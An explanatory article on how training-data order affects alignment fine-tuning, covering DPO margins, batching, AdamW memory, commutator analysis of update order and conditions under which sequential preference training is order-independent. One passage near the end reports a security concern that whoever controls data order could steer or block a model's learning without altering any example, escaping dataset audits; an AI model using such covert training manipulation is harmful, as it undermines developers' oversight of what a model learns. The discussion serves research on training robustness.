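# Data order and forgetting during alignment fine-tuning

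## How alignment fine-tuning works and where data order enters

Alignment fine-tuning is further training meant to make a language model behave as its developers want, for example by following instructions or refusing dangerous requests. It starts from a pre-trained model, a neural network that has learned from a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). Developers then adjust the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, using a much smaller set of examples of the behaviour they want. Training processes these examples in small groups, and each group adjusts weights that earlier groups have already changed. Two runs that use the same examples the same number of times can therefore produce different models if the order differs.

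### Supervised fine-tuning and DPO

Most open recipes begin with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), where each example is a prompt with a response worth imitating. Training tries to lower the loss, which is the negative log-probability of that response under the model, summed over its tokens. SFT examples show what to write but not what to avoid. Preference data show both, because each preference pair is a prompt with two responses, one marked as better (chosen) and one as worse (rejected).

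The older way to use such pairs is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first fit a separate reward model that scores responses, then train the language model to achieve high scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) derives a formula for the best possible model under that penalised objective, then rearranges it to express the reward in terms of the language model's own probabilities. The resulting method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), needs no separate reward model and trains the language model directly on the pairs.

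DPO compares two models. The trained model changes with every update, while the reference model stays frozen, usually in the state in which SFT left it. Write p(y) for the probability that the trained model gives to response y after the prompt, and ref(y) for the reference model's probability. The reward margin m of a pair is

m = β × [ log( p(chosen) / ref(chosen) ) − log( p(rejected) / ref(rejected) ) ]

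and the DPO loss on that pair is

loss = −log σ(m), where σ(m) = 1 / (1 + e^(−m)).

The loss on a dataset is the average loss over its pairs. The constant β comes from the RLHF objective, where it sets the strength of the penalty for diverging from the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default. A margin of zero means that training has not changed the model's preference for the chosen response over the rejected one, and a positive margin means that this preference has grown.

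The documentation for Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, a widely used open-source training tool, gives an example with the prompt "The sky is", the chosen response "blue" and the rejected response "green". Suppose the reference model gives "blue" a probability of 0.50 and "green" 0.05. The trained model starts out identical to the reference model, so both ratios are 1, the margin is 0 and the loss is log 2, about 0.693. If training then moves the probabilities to 0.60 and 0.02, the ratios become 1.2 and 0.4. Their natural logarithms are 0.182 and −0.916, which differ by 1.099. With β at 0.1, the margin is 0.110 and the loss falls to 0.640.

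The loss depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios. If training lowered the probability of "blue" to 0.40 and that of "green" to 0.0133, the margin would be the same 0.110, even though the chosen answer had become less likely. In *Lecture 6* of his online course on RLHF, Lambert describes this pattern in a DPO run on a one-billion-parameter Olmo model, where the margin widens while the chosen response's probability can drift down.

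A positive margin also doesn't guarantee that the model would give the chosen answer. If the reference model gave "blue" a probability of 0.05 and "green" 0.50, and training changed these to 0.10 and 0.40, the margin would be 0.092, but "green" would still be four times as likely as "blue". Whether a model has "kept" a preference therefore depends partly on the measure used. Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on one preference objective and then another, and they report the reward margin in *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*. For individual pairs, they also compare the two responses' average log-probability per token, without using the reference model.

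The gradient of the loss, which determines how an update changes the model's parameters, multiplies each pair's contribution by β and by a weight, σ(−m). In the worked example, that weight is 0.5 at the start and 0.473 after the shift, so the pair still produces updates nearly as strong as at the start. With a larger β, the same shift reduces the weight much more. *WildTrace* (2026), a study of training-data detection, used a β of 5 in a DPO run on the seven-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model. Under the loss above, the same shift in probabilities would then give a margin of 5.49 and a weight of 0.004, and another encounter with the pair would change very little. A pair's contribution therefore depends on the state of the model when the pair arrives, and that state depends on the examples that came earlier.

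### From examples to updates

Training software takes a small group of examples, called a minibatch or batch, averages the gradients over those examples and updates the weights once. An epoch is one pass over the whole training set. Bhandari and colleagues' runs on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness preferences, used up to 9,000 pairs in batches of 32, or at most about 281 updates per epoch. The shuffle seed is a number that sets the random order in which the software draws the examples, and the same seed in the same software gives the same order.

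A learning rate schedule sets the step size at each update. Typically the rate climbs from zero during a short warm-up, then declines linearly or along a cosine curve. The schedule makes an example's position in training matter even if nothing is forgotten. Hugging Face's DPO defaults are three epochs and a linear decline without warm-up, so the rate averages 83% of its peak in the first epoch and 17% in the last. Within a single pass, late examples get smaller steps, but fewer later updates can undo their effect, so forgetting within a pass has to be measured separately.

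The optimiser, usually AdamW, turns gradients into weight changes. Its momentum term replaces the current gradient with a running average of recent ones, so a batch continues to affect updates after it has been processed. AdamW also divides each weight's step by the square root of a running average of that weight's past squared gradients, which shortens the step where gradients have been large. With the default constants of 0.9 and 0.999, the two averages reach back over roughly 10 and 1,000 updates, so the second reaches back further than the full length of a 281-update run. AdamW can also apply weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly towards zero at each step, but Hugging Face's default sets it to zero.

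Many experiments save computation with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices, called adapters, whose product is added to each large weight matrix. Bhandari and colleagues' adapters have about 84 million trainable parameters, roughly 1% of the model. Much of the evidence on data order comes from training such adapters, and the effects may differ in size in runs that train every weight.

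### The places where order enters

Order enters an alignment run at five points.

- The shuffle inside an epoch. In PyTorch, the software library under most of this work, *Explanation for shuffle in Dataloader* describes the usual procedure: shuffle the indices of the complete dataset once per epoch, then cut the shuffled list into batches. If training stops early, the shuffle also selects the data. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) documents such a run on OLMo 2, in mid-training, a late phase of pre-training. The loader shuffled all chunks of text once from seed 42, and the run ended after 97.1% of them, so the seed decided which 2.9% the model never saw. The learning rate was also zero for the last 11 of 23,852 updates, and the chunks in those batches had no effect on the weights.
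- The grouping into batches. Two pairs in the same batch act on the same weights, and their gradients average out into one step. In successive batches, the second pair acts on weights that the first has changed. A different batch size therefore alters the run even if the sequence of examples stays as it was.
- Repetition over epochs. With a fresh shuffle each time, a pair may close one epoch and open the next, or open one and close the next. In a set of N pairs, the distance between two consecutive encounters can be anything from 1 to 2N − 1 positions. Many DPO stages last one epoch, *WildTrace*'s among them, and then there is no second encounter to repair a loss.
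- The sequence of datasets. Developers can finish training on one dataset before they start the next (sequential training) or shuffle several together (mixed training). In Bhandari and colleagues' sequential runs, the reference model for the second dataset is the model that the first one produced. Swapping the datasets changes the reference as well as the order of the updates.
- The sequence of stages. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on that open model family, puts supervised fine-tuning first, preference tuning second and reinforcement learning last. The one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 recipe in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* has 13,466 SFT updates over two epochs, then 2,905 DPO updates over one epoch, then two stages of reinforcement learning.

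Developers choose the order of datasets and stages, and usually report it in their papers. They generally leave the order of examples within a dataset to a random number generator.

### Why order is a hidden variable

Someone who runs Hugging Face's DPO example gets random sampling, a general seed of 42 and no separate seed for the data. According to the documentation for Hugging Face's general trainer, the sampler uses the general seed when it has none of its own. The data order is then completely determined, though nobody has chosen it. Bhandari and colleagues also list 42 among their settings. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, tested the folk belief that 42 beats other seeds and found no seed that was better across tasks.

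Researchers seldom vary the seed. Zhou and colleagues cite a 2022 review by Steven Bethard of 85 computational linguistics papers, 24 of which used a single fixed seed. Cost is the obvious reason, and Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, use it to explain why such comparisons are rare in large models. One exception in alignment research is *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026), which reports its main results as means and standard deviations over three seeds, although its seeds vary both the subsample and the order.

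Evidence that data order can matter goes back to smaller models. In experiments on BERT, an early language model, *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020) found that the best of many runs differing only in their seeds scored well above the expected result of a single run, especially on small datasets. More recently, *Dual-Node NVIDIA DGX Spark over Tailscale* (2026) compared two cybersecurity fine-tuning set-ups that used no alignment data and had identical rows and epochs but different shuffled orders. Their scores on questions about threat reports differed by 13 points. However, two runs of the same set-up differed by up to 10.8 points, so the whole gap cannot be attributed to the particular order. For safety training, the cleanest evidence so far is from Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026). In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, they found that a seed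 controlling only example order accounted for 19% of the variance in a safety score across 150 small models.

Most seeds control more than data order, which makes older results hard to interpret. In a LoRA run, the seed also sets the adapters' random starting values and usually the dropout, the random switching-off of parts of the network during training. *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026), on adapters for an image-and-text task, shows how a single seed can mislead. At seed 42, the error rate seemed to fall steadily from 0.049 to 0.035 as the training set grew. Three new seeds on the same data gave averages between 0.0397 and 0.0407 at every size, and the trend disappeared. Order was one of several things that changed between those runs, so the result measures seed noise as a whole. Order noise, the spread that comes from order with all else fixed, can only be smaller, and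 isolating it requires a design like that of Chang and colleagues.

### Three separate questions

Order sensitivity is how much the finished model changes when the same examples come in a different order. Discussions of it often treat three questions as one, though they can have different answers.

Changing the data order almost always changes the final weights. This alone is weak evidence of a change in behaviour, since very different weights can produce nearly the same behaviour. Even a repeat run with the same order may end with slightly different weights, because arithmetic on graphics processors is not perfectly repeatable.

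Another question is whether order changes average scores, such as accuracy on a benchmark, the share of harmful requests refused or the mean reward margin. The answer depends on which average one measures. In the cybersecurity runs, validation loss varied by only about 0.00005, while scores on questions moved by about ten points.

The last question is whether order changes which individual preferences survive, which cannot be answered from a stable average. Zhou and colleagues give the example of two models that are each 60% accurate but agree on only 20% of their answers, the lowest agreement possible at that accuracy. They measured much less disagreement when they fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a 2019 language model, with five seeds on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. Accuracy averaged 85.05% with a spread of 0.24 points, yet models from two different seeds disagreed on about 5% of the questions.

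With preference data, the mean reward margin and the share of pairs with a positive margin can move in opposite directions. A pair's margin is positive when the trained model favours the chosen response more than the original model did. Bhandari and colleagues trained a model first on helpfulness and then on harmlessness, using PKU-SafeRLHF, a public dataset that labels both. During the harmlessness stage, the mean margin on helpfulness pairs rose from 0.62 to 1.23, but the share of those pairs with a positive margin fell from 67.3% to 57.4%.

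## Why the same examples in a different order give a different model

An ideal learner would reach the same conclusions from its training data in any order. Suppose someone estimates how often a coin lands heads, starting with every possible bias equally likely and applying Bayes' rule after each toss. Each update multiplies the current probability of each bias by the likelihood of the result, and the order of multiplication doesn't change the product. Seven heads and three tails therefore give an estimate of 8/12, about 0.67, whatever order they came in.

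The order of the examples doesn't affect the model if every gradient descent update uses the average gradient over the whole training set. With smaller batches, order matters because each batch's gradient depends on weights that earlier batches have changed.

### Two updates in two orders

Suppose we train a model on two batches, A and B, using stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the simplest training rule, which subtracts the batch's gradient times a learning rate η from the weights. Let g_A and g_B be the gradients of the two losses at the starting weights θ0, and H_A and H_B their Hessians there. A Hessian is the matrix of a loss's second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes as the weights move.

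An update on A moves the weights to θ0 − η g_A. The next update uses B's gradient at this new point, which for a small step is approximately

g_B − η H_B g_A.

Adding up the two updates gives the endpoint of A-then-B:

θ_AB = θ0 − η (g_A + g_B) + η² H_B g_A + terms of order η³.

Exchanging the letters gives the endpoint of B-then-A:

θ_BA = θ0 − η (g_A + g_B) + η² H_A g_B + terms of order η³.

The terms in η are identical and cancel in the difference, which leaves

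θ_AB − θ_BA = η² (H_B g_A − H_A g_B) + terms of order η³.

Mathematicians call the expression in parentheses a Lie bracket, or commutator. *The Geometry of Sequential Learning* (Sweeney, 2026) proves the formula with an explicit bound on the remainder, for losses whose Hessians change smoothly near the starting point. The term H_B g_A is the change that A's update causes in B's gradient. In DPO, part of that change comes from the weight σ(−m) on each pair. If training on pair A raises pair B's margin m, B's update will be weaker.

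A model with a single weight θ illustrates the formula. Let loss A be ½(θ − 1)², with curvature 1 and its minimum at +1, and let loss B be (3/2)(θ + 1)², with curvature 3 and its minimum at −1. Training starts at θ = 0, where the gradients are −1 for A and 3 for B, and uses a learning rate of 0.1.

- A then B: the update on A moves the weight to 0.1. B's gradient there is 3.3, so the second update moves the weight to −0.23.
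- B then A: the update on B moves the weight to −0.3. A's gradient there is −1.3, so the second update moves the weight to −0.17.

The gap is −0.06, and the formula gives 0.01 × (3 × (−1) − 1 × 3) = −0.06. The match is exact because a quadratic loss has constant curvature, so the higher-order terms are zero. A single update on the sum of the two gradients would put the weight at −0.20, halfway between the two endpoints.

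Each loss ends lower when its own update comes last. Loss A is 0.684 when its update comes last and 0.756 when it comes first. For loss B, the values are 0.889 and 1.033. For two quadratic losses in one weight, the bracket equals the product of the curvatures times the difference between the minima, here 3 × (−2). If both losses had the same minimum, the order would make no difference.

### From two updates to many

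*How iteration composition influences convergence and stability in deep learning* (Dherin, Avelin and colleagues, 2025) extends the formula to a longer run. Reversing the order of n batches changes the endpoint by η² times a sum of brackets, one for each pair of batches, plus higher-order terms. A run of 281 updates has 39,340 such pairs, and their brackets can add up or cancel. The paper cautions that the higher-order terms seem to matter, so the sum alone does not reliably give the endpoint of the reversed run.

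They also work through a simple case of forgetting. The loss is θ²/2, each batch's gradient has random noise, and the learning rate h is constant. After n batches, the noise from batch i affects θ with weight h(1 − h)^(n−i). With h = 0.1, the first of 20 batches has 14% of the last one's weight, so the final θ depends mostly on recent batches. It also never settles, because each new batch adds noise with the full weight h.

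Dherin and colleagues isolated the effect of order by reversing it. Their "backward" procedure returns to the initial weights at every step and applies all the batches received so far, from newest to oldest. The sequence therefore always ends with the same early batches, and the weights converge to a single point if each update brings any two sets of weights closer together. Under the same condition, ordinary training converges only to a probability distribution over endpoints. In experiments with a small image classifier (ResNet-18 on the CIFAR-10 dataset, batches of 8, 2,000 steps), the backward curves were much steadier than those from ordinary training. The method is a proof of concept, since 2,000 backward steps require about two million updates. In practice, people reduce the noise by lowering the learning rate instead.

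### Predicting which order is better

Developers who train on several datasets in turn usually care about some target, such as the loss on a held-out set E. Write g_E for the gradient of that loss. To leading order, the loss on E after A-then-B minus the loss after B-then-A is η² times a score:

score = g_E · (H_B g_A − H_A g_B).

A negative score means that it is better to train on A first. Sweeney evaluates g_E at θ0 − η(g_A + g_B), the point both orders reach if we ignore the η² terms. If the target in the one-weight example is loss A, that point is −0.20, A's gradient there is −1.2 and the bracket is −6, so the score is 7.2. Multiplying this by 0.01 gives 0.072, which is exactly the difference between 0.756 and 0.684. The positive sign correctly indicates that it is better to train on B first.

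Computing the score takes three gradients and two Hessian-vector products, each of which requires about as much compute as two gradients. These products don't require the full Hessian, which would be far too large to store for a language model. The total is equivalent to about seven gradient evaluations, compared with 4k for trying both orders with k steps per dataset.

The DPO test used Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, and treated the sources within UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, as separate datasets. Sweeney trained in both orders for 356 combinations of two sources and a target. With one step per source, the score correctly predicted the better order in 352 cases (98.9%). With 20 steps per source, the score, still computed at the starting point, was correct in 257 cases (72.2%), compared with 50% for guessing. Supervised fine-tuning gave nearly the same figures, 98.1% and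 73.1%. The DPO test excluded pairs in which both sources came from the flan_v2 collection, because their brackets were close to zero.

A simpler rule is to train last on the dataset whose gradient is closest to the target's direction. On general text with a one-billion-parameter Llama model, that rule was right 77.5% of the time, compared with 93.6% for the bracket. The Hessians therefore contain information about order that the gradients alone don't.

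The one-weight example suggests why accuracy falls with longer training but stays above chance. With 20 steps on each loss, A-then-B ends at about −1.00 and B-then-A at about +0.76, a gap of −1.76. Scaling the bracket up to 20 steps each predicts a gap of −24, which has the right sign but is almost 14 times too large. In a real model, the bracket also changes direction as the weights move, so eventually the predicted sign becomes wrong too. In a larger set of 1,020 trials on the same Llama model, accuracy was 93.0% at one step per dataset, 81.5% at 20 and 65.3% at 50.

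The number of possible orders quickly becomes too large to test, reaching 3.6 million for ten datasets. Sweeney instead scores each pair of datasets by which should come earlier and by how much, then ranks each dataset by its total over all its pairs. Because Hessians are symmetric, computing the totals takes only one gradient and one Hessian-vector product per dataset, plus the target's gradient. With three datasets, this ranking found the best of the six possible orders 79% of the time, compared with 87.5% when all six orders were scored in full. For 85 programming languages with Python as the target, the ranking reached the 99th percentile of 500 random orders.

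These results come from very short runs. The 85-language test took one step per language, and a version with five steps and ten languages reached the 86th percentile. The longest pairwise test had only 100 updates, about a third of an epoch for 9,000 pairs in batches of 32. The main tests trained only two weight matrices in the model's last layer, or 1–2% of its parameters. When Sweeney trained the corresponding matrices in eight layers of the Llama model, accuracy was 80.9%.

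High accuracy is also weak evidence of how much the order matters. On the Llama model, with a learning rate of 0.001 and one step per dataset, target loss differed between the two orders by about 0.0003 on average. The score also concerns average loss, so it doesn't identify which individual preferences a model would keep. Sweeney suggests using a protected capability as the target to find the order that harms it least. That would be the natural use in safety training, but the DPO experiments used ordinary preference data.

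### How long the trace of an order lasts

If order changes the weights in a predictable direction, we should be able to tell from the finished weights which order produced them. *Commutator Memory* (Sweeney, 2026) tested this on four language models. Each case compared two models trained on the same two datasets in opposite orders, with one SGD step on each dataset. Using the direction of the bracket, the method correctly identified which model was trained in which order in 66 of 72 cases (92%). This test requires both models, the starting weights and the two datasets. With only one finished model, the method did no better than chance on three of the four language models.

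The same paper uses the bracket to undo the effect of training order. In short DPO runs with SGD, subtracting η² times the bracket from the A-then-B model closed a median of 77% of the gap in held-out loss between that model and the B-then-A model. This is good evidence that the bracket accounts for most of the difference in such runs. The correction works only if the bracket is computed on the same batches that trained the models.

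The effect was concentrated in a few output tokens. For each pair of datasets, Sweeney scored every token in the vocabulary by its share of the predicted loss gap. When the two datasets were computer code and legal text, nine of the 20 highest-scoring tokens were digits. On a four-billion-parameter Qwen model, reducing the training weight of the ten highest-scoring tokens shrank the gap by a median of 32%, while doing the same to equally common tokens with scores near zero had almost no effect. A small difference in average loss can therefore hide a large difference on a few outputs. These datasets were ordinary text, so preference data would need a separate test.

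The trace weakened when Sweeney trained both versions of the Qwen model on the same additional batches from a third dataset. In the runs where the trace was present at the start, the median share remaining was 27% after four updates, 14% after eight and 7% after 16. These figures cover only the original direction, and the two models could still differ in others. Still, the effect of a chance early ordering seems to need some reinforcement to last in that form.

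### Why AdamW makes order matter more

Everything so far assumes SGD, which uses only the current gradient. Language models are usually trained with AdamW, whose updates also depend on past gradients through running averages. Sweeney (2026) shows in *Optimizer Memory Makes Shuffle Order a First-Order Source of Fine-Tuning Noise* that this dependence changes how the order effect scales with the learning rate.

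Momentum alone is enough to produce the change. At each step, the optimiser multiplies its running average by β, usually 0.9, adds (1 − β) times the new gradient, and moves the weights by η times the result. A gradient that arrives at position r in a window of K updates contributes (1 − β) at once, (1 − β)β at the next step, and so on to the end of the window. Its total weight is

1 − β^(K−r+1).

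With momentum, the first gradient in a window of 16 updates has a weight of 0.815 and the last only 0.100, because most of the last gradient's effect is still in the running average and hasn't been applied to the parameters. Changing the order therefore leaves a difference proportional to η, whereas under SGD every gradient has the same weight and the terms in η cancel.

Running the one-weight example with each optimiser shows the change in scaling. The table gives the final weight after one step on loss A and then one on loss B, minus the final weight when the order is reversed. The running averages start at zero, and AdamW uses its default constants with no weight decay.

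| Optimiser | Gap at η = 0.1 | Gap at η = 0.01 | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | −0.060 | −0.0006 | 100 times |
| Momentum, β = 0.9 | +0.035 | +0.0036 | about 10 times |
| AdamW | +0.185 | +0.0190 | about 10 times |

The sign also changes, because the weight ends closer to the minimum of the last loss under SGD but closer to that of the first under the other two. AdamW has the largest gap because it divides each step by the recent size of the gradients. Its first step from empty averages has the same length for any gradient of reasonable size, so A's gradient of −1 moves the weight as far as B's gradient of 3 would. A two-step run exaggerates these effects, but it shows why a rule derived for SGD might fail under AdamW. In Sweeney's tests on the Llama model, the bracket's accuracy under AdamW was close to guessing throughout, at 47.7% with five steps per dataset, 57.1% with 20 and 46.7%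 with 50. A version that accounted for the optimiser's averages reached 59.6% at ten steps.

The general theorem depends on the weights and the optimiser's running averages changing at different rates. When the learning rate η shrinks, the weights move less at each step, but the running averages still decay by the same factor. Positions in the order are therefore weighted as unevenly as before, and the gap between two orders shrinks only in proportion to η. Sweeney tested this explanation by lengthening the optimiser's memory as the learning rate fell, so that the averages changed no faster than the weights. The gap then shrank with η², as it does under SGD.

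A more direct test measured the spread of outcomes over many orders. Sweeney trained a one-billion-parameter Pythia model for a while with adapters, saved the weights and the optimiser's averages, and replayed short windows from that state in different orders and at different learning rates. The arithmetic was exactly repeatable, so only the order and the learning rate varied. If the difference between two orders grows as η², where η is the learning rate, its variance should grow as η⁴. If it grows as η, the variance should grow as η². The measured variance grew as η to the power 4.00 for SGD, 2.00 for momentum with fixed β and 1.83 for AdamW. Halving the learning rate would divide the variance by 16 under SGD but by less than 4 under AdamW, so lowering it reduces order noise much less under AdamW than the SGD formula implies.

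With some simplification of AdamW, the leading part of this variance has a formula:

variance ≈ η² × K/(K − 1) × (spread between batches) × (unevenness of position weights).

The spread between batches is the variance of how strongly each one pushes the measured outcome. The unevenness is the sum of squared deviations of the position weights from their mean. If all batches pushed the outcome equally, their order would make no difference at this level. In tests with 64 orders each, the simplified theory ranked the orders well, with correlations of 0.75 to 0.98, but predicted the size of the differences less accurately. The same paper found that close comparisons can reverse under another shuffle seed, so it uses the variance to estimate how many seeds a comparison needs.

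Image classifiers provide independent evidence. In *Process-Tensor Tomography of SGD*, Sevetlidis and Pavlidis (2026) trained two copies of a network on the same images, distorted differently for each copy (for example, by blurring or changing colours), and then gave both copies the same second set of updates. The copies' predictions moved further apart during that second phase, and more so with higher momentum. When the researchers emptied the optimiser's running averages between the two phases, the extra divergence disappeared. The experiment tested how past updates change the effect of later ones, rather than the effect of reordering the same examples, but it points to the same cause.

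### Whether the effect survives a whole run

The theorem describes a short window in which the weights hardly move. A fine-tuning run contains many such windows, and their order effects can cancel. If each window has its own random shuffle, as in ordinary shuffling, the effects add up like the steps of a random walk, so N windows produce about √N times the effect of one. If every window has the same bias, they can produce N times the effect. Training on one dataset to the end before starting the next is closer to this case. For 281 updates in windows of 16, the factors are roughly 4 and 17. Both figures depend on conditions Sweeney sets, including that later training doesn't amplify earlier differences.

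The objection is even stronger for momentum alone. Later updates add a gradient's missing weight, so the first batch in a window outweighs the last only temporarily. By the formula above, with β at 0.9, only the final 21 batches of a 281-update run would finish with weights below 0.9. If the learning rate falls linearly to zero over that run, those batches also have learning rates below about 8% of the peak, so momentum's direct effect on the finished model should be small.

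AdamW's average of squared gradients is harder to dismiss, because it still includes early gradients at the end of a run of this length and it rescales each step instead of delaying part of it. An early batch with unusually large gradients can therefore shrink the updates from later batches. The theorem covers this effect, but the experiments measured it in short windows of supervised fine-tuning, and its size over a complete DPO run is still unknown.

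### Order as a learning signal

*The Order Is The Message* (LeDoux, 2026) makes a much stronger claim, that order is itself a source of information. LeDoux starts from the same term as the bracket, the change −η H_B g_A that one batch's update makes to the next batch's gradient. Under random shuffling, these changes point in unrelated directions and tend to cancel. If the same order repeats in every epoch, they can reinforce one another, and the model may learn something that no single example contains.

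The experiment trained a small two-layer transformer, a miniature of the networks behind language models, to add two numbers modulo 9,973, using 0.3% of the possible sums. Four runs used the same examples, starting weights and AdamW settings, and differed only in order:

- With a fresh random shuffle every epoch, the model memorised the training sums but got only 0.30% of new sums right after 5,000 epochs.
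- With one random order repeated every epoch, it reached 99.5% on new sums by epoch 659.
- With an order that stepped through the numbers in strides of 99, it reached 99.5% by epoch 487.
- With the examples sorted by their answers, it never rose above chance, even on the training sums.

The model from the strided run represented numbers with waves, and its main frequency was 101, which is 9,973 divided by 99, rounded. The same frequency appeared with all six seeds LeDoux tried, including one whose model stalled at 20–25% accuracy. No individual sum contains the number 99, so this is convincing evidence that the model learned a pattern from the order itself.

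To measure the size of the effect, LeDoux repeatedly returned to the weights at the start of an epoch and ran three extra epochs with different shuffles. The average gradient over those runs gave a direction common to all orders, and LeDoux attributed the part of the actual epoch's gradient outside that direction to order. By this measure, order accounted for about 85% of the size of each epoch's gradient, and for 87% even with fresh shuffling. Three shuffles estimate the common direction imperfectly, and any error is counted as an effect of order, although LeDoux reports that a fourth shuffle made little difference.

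Data order can account for a large share of the gradient without making a large difference to the finished model. Sweeney makes this point in reply, and LeDoux also says that order effects cancel over many epochs of random shuffling. With fresh shuffles, the order part of the gradient was about 2.8 times as large as the common part. If each part kept its size from epoch to epoch and the order parts pointed in unrelated directions, then after 100 epochs the common part would add up to 100 units and the order part to only about 28.

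But that cancellation takes many epochs, and alignment fine-tuning often has just one. By the same calculation, the order part would be 2.8 times the common part after a single epoch. That ratio, though, comes from a task chosen so that the model would learn very little from the examples alone. In a preliminary test modulo 97, with about a quarter of the possible sums to learn from, the model trained on freshly shuffled data also learned to add, and training in a fixed order was only about 20% faster. The task also favors order effects, because almost any repeated order of the numbers contains wave patterns that help with modular addition. Preference data have no obvious equivalent, and a run of one to three epochs has little chance to repeat an order hundreds of times.

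LeDoux also raises the security concern that someone who controlled the order could influence a model without changing any example, and an audit of the dataset would find nothing wrong. The sorted run shows that order alone can prevent learning, at least on this task. Steering a language model's preferences through order alone would be a much harder test. Measuring how much ordinary shuffles affect behaviour requires comparing finished models, as Chang and colleagues did with their 150 small ones.

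## When the order of preference data should not matter

The order effects described so far arise because each update changes the gradient of the next. If training reaches the exact minimum of its loss, and the loss has only one, the order of the updates does not affect the final model. Tamine, Sakhi and colleagues (2025), in *Shapley-Based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization*, use this idea to prove that training on several preference datasets in turn can produce the same model in any order. They wanted to measure how much each of nine data sources contributes to an aligned model. The standard method requires training a separate model for every combination of sources, which takes 511 runs, but nine runs are enough if the sources' effects add up.

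### Why the effects add up

The theorem covers DPO and related methods whose loss depends on the reward margin. One of these is identity preference optimisation (IPO), whose loss is lowest when the margin on each pair is exactly ½, whereas DPO's loss keeps falling as the margin grows.

The argument is easiest to follow in log-odds. The log-odds of response y over response y′ are log(p(y)/p(y′)), which is zero when the two are equally likely. The reward margin is β times the change in log-odds since the reference model. The proof has four steps:

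1. The loss on a source depends only on changes in log-odds from the reference. The reference's own log-odds don't appear in it separately.
2. If one set of changes minimises the loss, that set depends on the source's data, the loss function and β, and is the same for every reference model.
3. Each stage uses the current model as both starting point and reference. Training to the exact minimum therefore adds the source's fixed changes to whatever log-odds the model already had.
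4. After the last stage, the log-odds equal the original ones plus the sum of all the changes. A sum doesn't depend on order, so neither do the final model's probabilities.

*How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for IPO with the same structure. The best model's log-probability for a response is the reference model's log-probability, plus a term from the comparisons and a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one.

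Suppose a model starts out giving y and y′ equal probability. Source 1 adds 1.0 to the log-odds of y over y′, and source 2 subtracts 0.4. The log-odds end at 0.6 in either order, so y has a probability of about 0.65 if we count only these two responses. Under DPO with β at 0.1, source 1 would have this effect if y won 52.5% of its comparisons with y′, and source 2 would have its effect if y won 49.0%.

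By the theorem, either order of training produces the same compromise, but the model need not keep both preferences. Source 2 alone would have made y′ the likelier response, yet after both stages y is likelier.

### What changes if the reference stays fixed

Now suppose developers keep the original model as the reference in both stages. Source 2's loss is then lowest at log-odds of −0.4, wherever training starts, so training on source 2 to that minimum erases what the model learned from source 1 about this prompt. The table gives the final log-odds, with the probability of y in parentheses.

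| Reference for the second stage | Source 1, then source 2 | Source 2, then source 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Current model | 0.6 (0.65) | 0.6 (0.65) |
| Original model | −0.4 (0.40) | 1.0 (0.73) |

Some developers keep the reference model fixed, and others update it. According to *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), a fixed reference makes training stable but may limit how far the model can adapt. *sDPO* (2024), an example of the updating approach, splits the available preference data into steps and argues for using a reference model that is already better aligned.

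The drawback of a moving reference is that nothing pulls the model back to where it began. Three rounds on source 1 would raise the log-odds to 3.0 and the probability of y to 0.95. With the original reference, the log-odds would stay at 1.0 however often training repeated the source. Chen and colleagues prove that over many rounds of IPO, if the responses have a sufficiently consistent ranking and the reference always moves to the latest model, the model eventually puts all its probability on the top response. Partly anchoring the reference to the original model prevents complete collapse, but the model can still come close to it.

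### How well the premises hold

Real training rarely reaches an exact optimum. If y wins three-quarters of its comparisons with y′ and β is 0.1, the DPO optimum multiplies the reference model's odds of y over y′ by 3 to the power of 10, or about 59,000, and a short run may stop well before reaching that ratio.

Stopping early doesn't necessarily make the order matter again. If each stage covers half the distance to its minimum and the reference moves, source 1 adds 0.5 and source 2 subtracts 0.2, which gives 0.3 in either order. With a fixed reference, the same half-steps give 0.05 if source 2 comes last and 0.40 if source 1 does.

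The requirement for a finite minimum is a more serious problem for DPO. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) shows that if y always beats y′ in the data, the loss keeps falling as the margin grows, and the optimum gives y′ a probability of zero for any β. In the paper's experiment with three responses and a consistent ranking, DPO converged to always giving the top response at every strength of regularisation tried, while IPO stayed close to the reference policy when regularisation was strong.

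Uncontradicted labels are common in preference data because many datasets have only one label per pair. Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) prove in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* that when no response appears in more than one pair, every DPO optimum has an infinite margin on every pair. Changing β can slow the margins' growth, but they are still infinite at the optimum. The additive argument then fails, because an infinite increase from one source and an infinite decrease from another have no defined sum.

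IPO has a finite target. With β at 0.1, its target margin of ½ means a change of 5 in the log-odds. But the minimum may not be unique. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues give an example with three responses in which the data compare only the first two. The loss fixes the ratio between those two probabilities but lets the third response have any probability. A language model can give an enormous number of responses to each prompt, and a typical dataset compares only two. A dataset also doesn't directly constrain responses to prompts it doesn't contain. The loss therefore has no single minimum for most of the model's behaviour, and the path of training helps determine the outcome.

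This is why the theorem requires a model that can change its answers to one prompt without affecting others. In such a model, two sources with no prompts in common couldn't interfere with each other, even with a fixed reference. Real models, however, share their weights across all prompts. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) shows that when a model can't represent every possible set of preferences, DPO may reverse some of them, and its result can depend on how often each comparison appears in the data.

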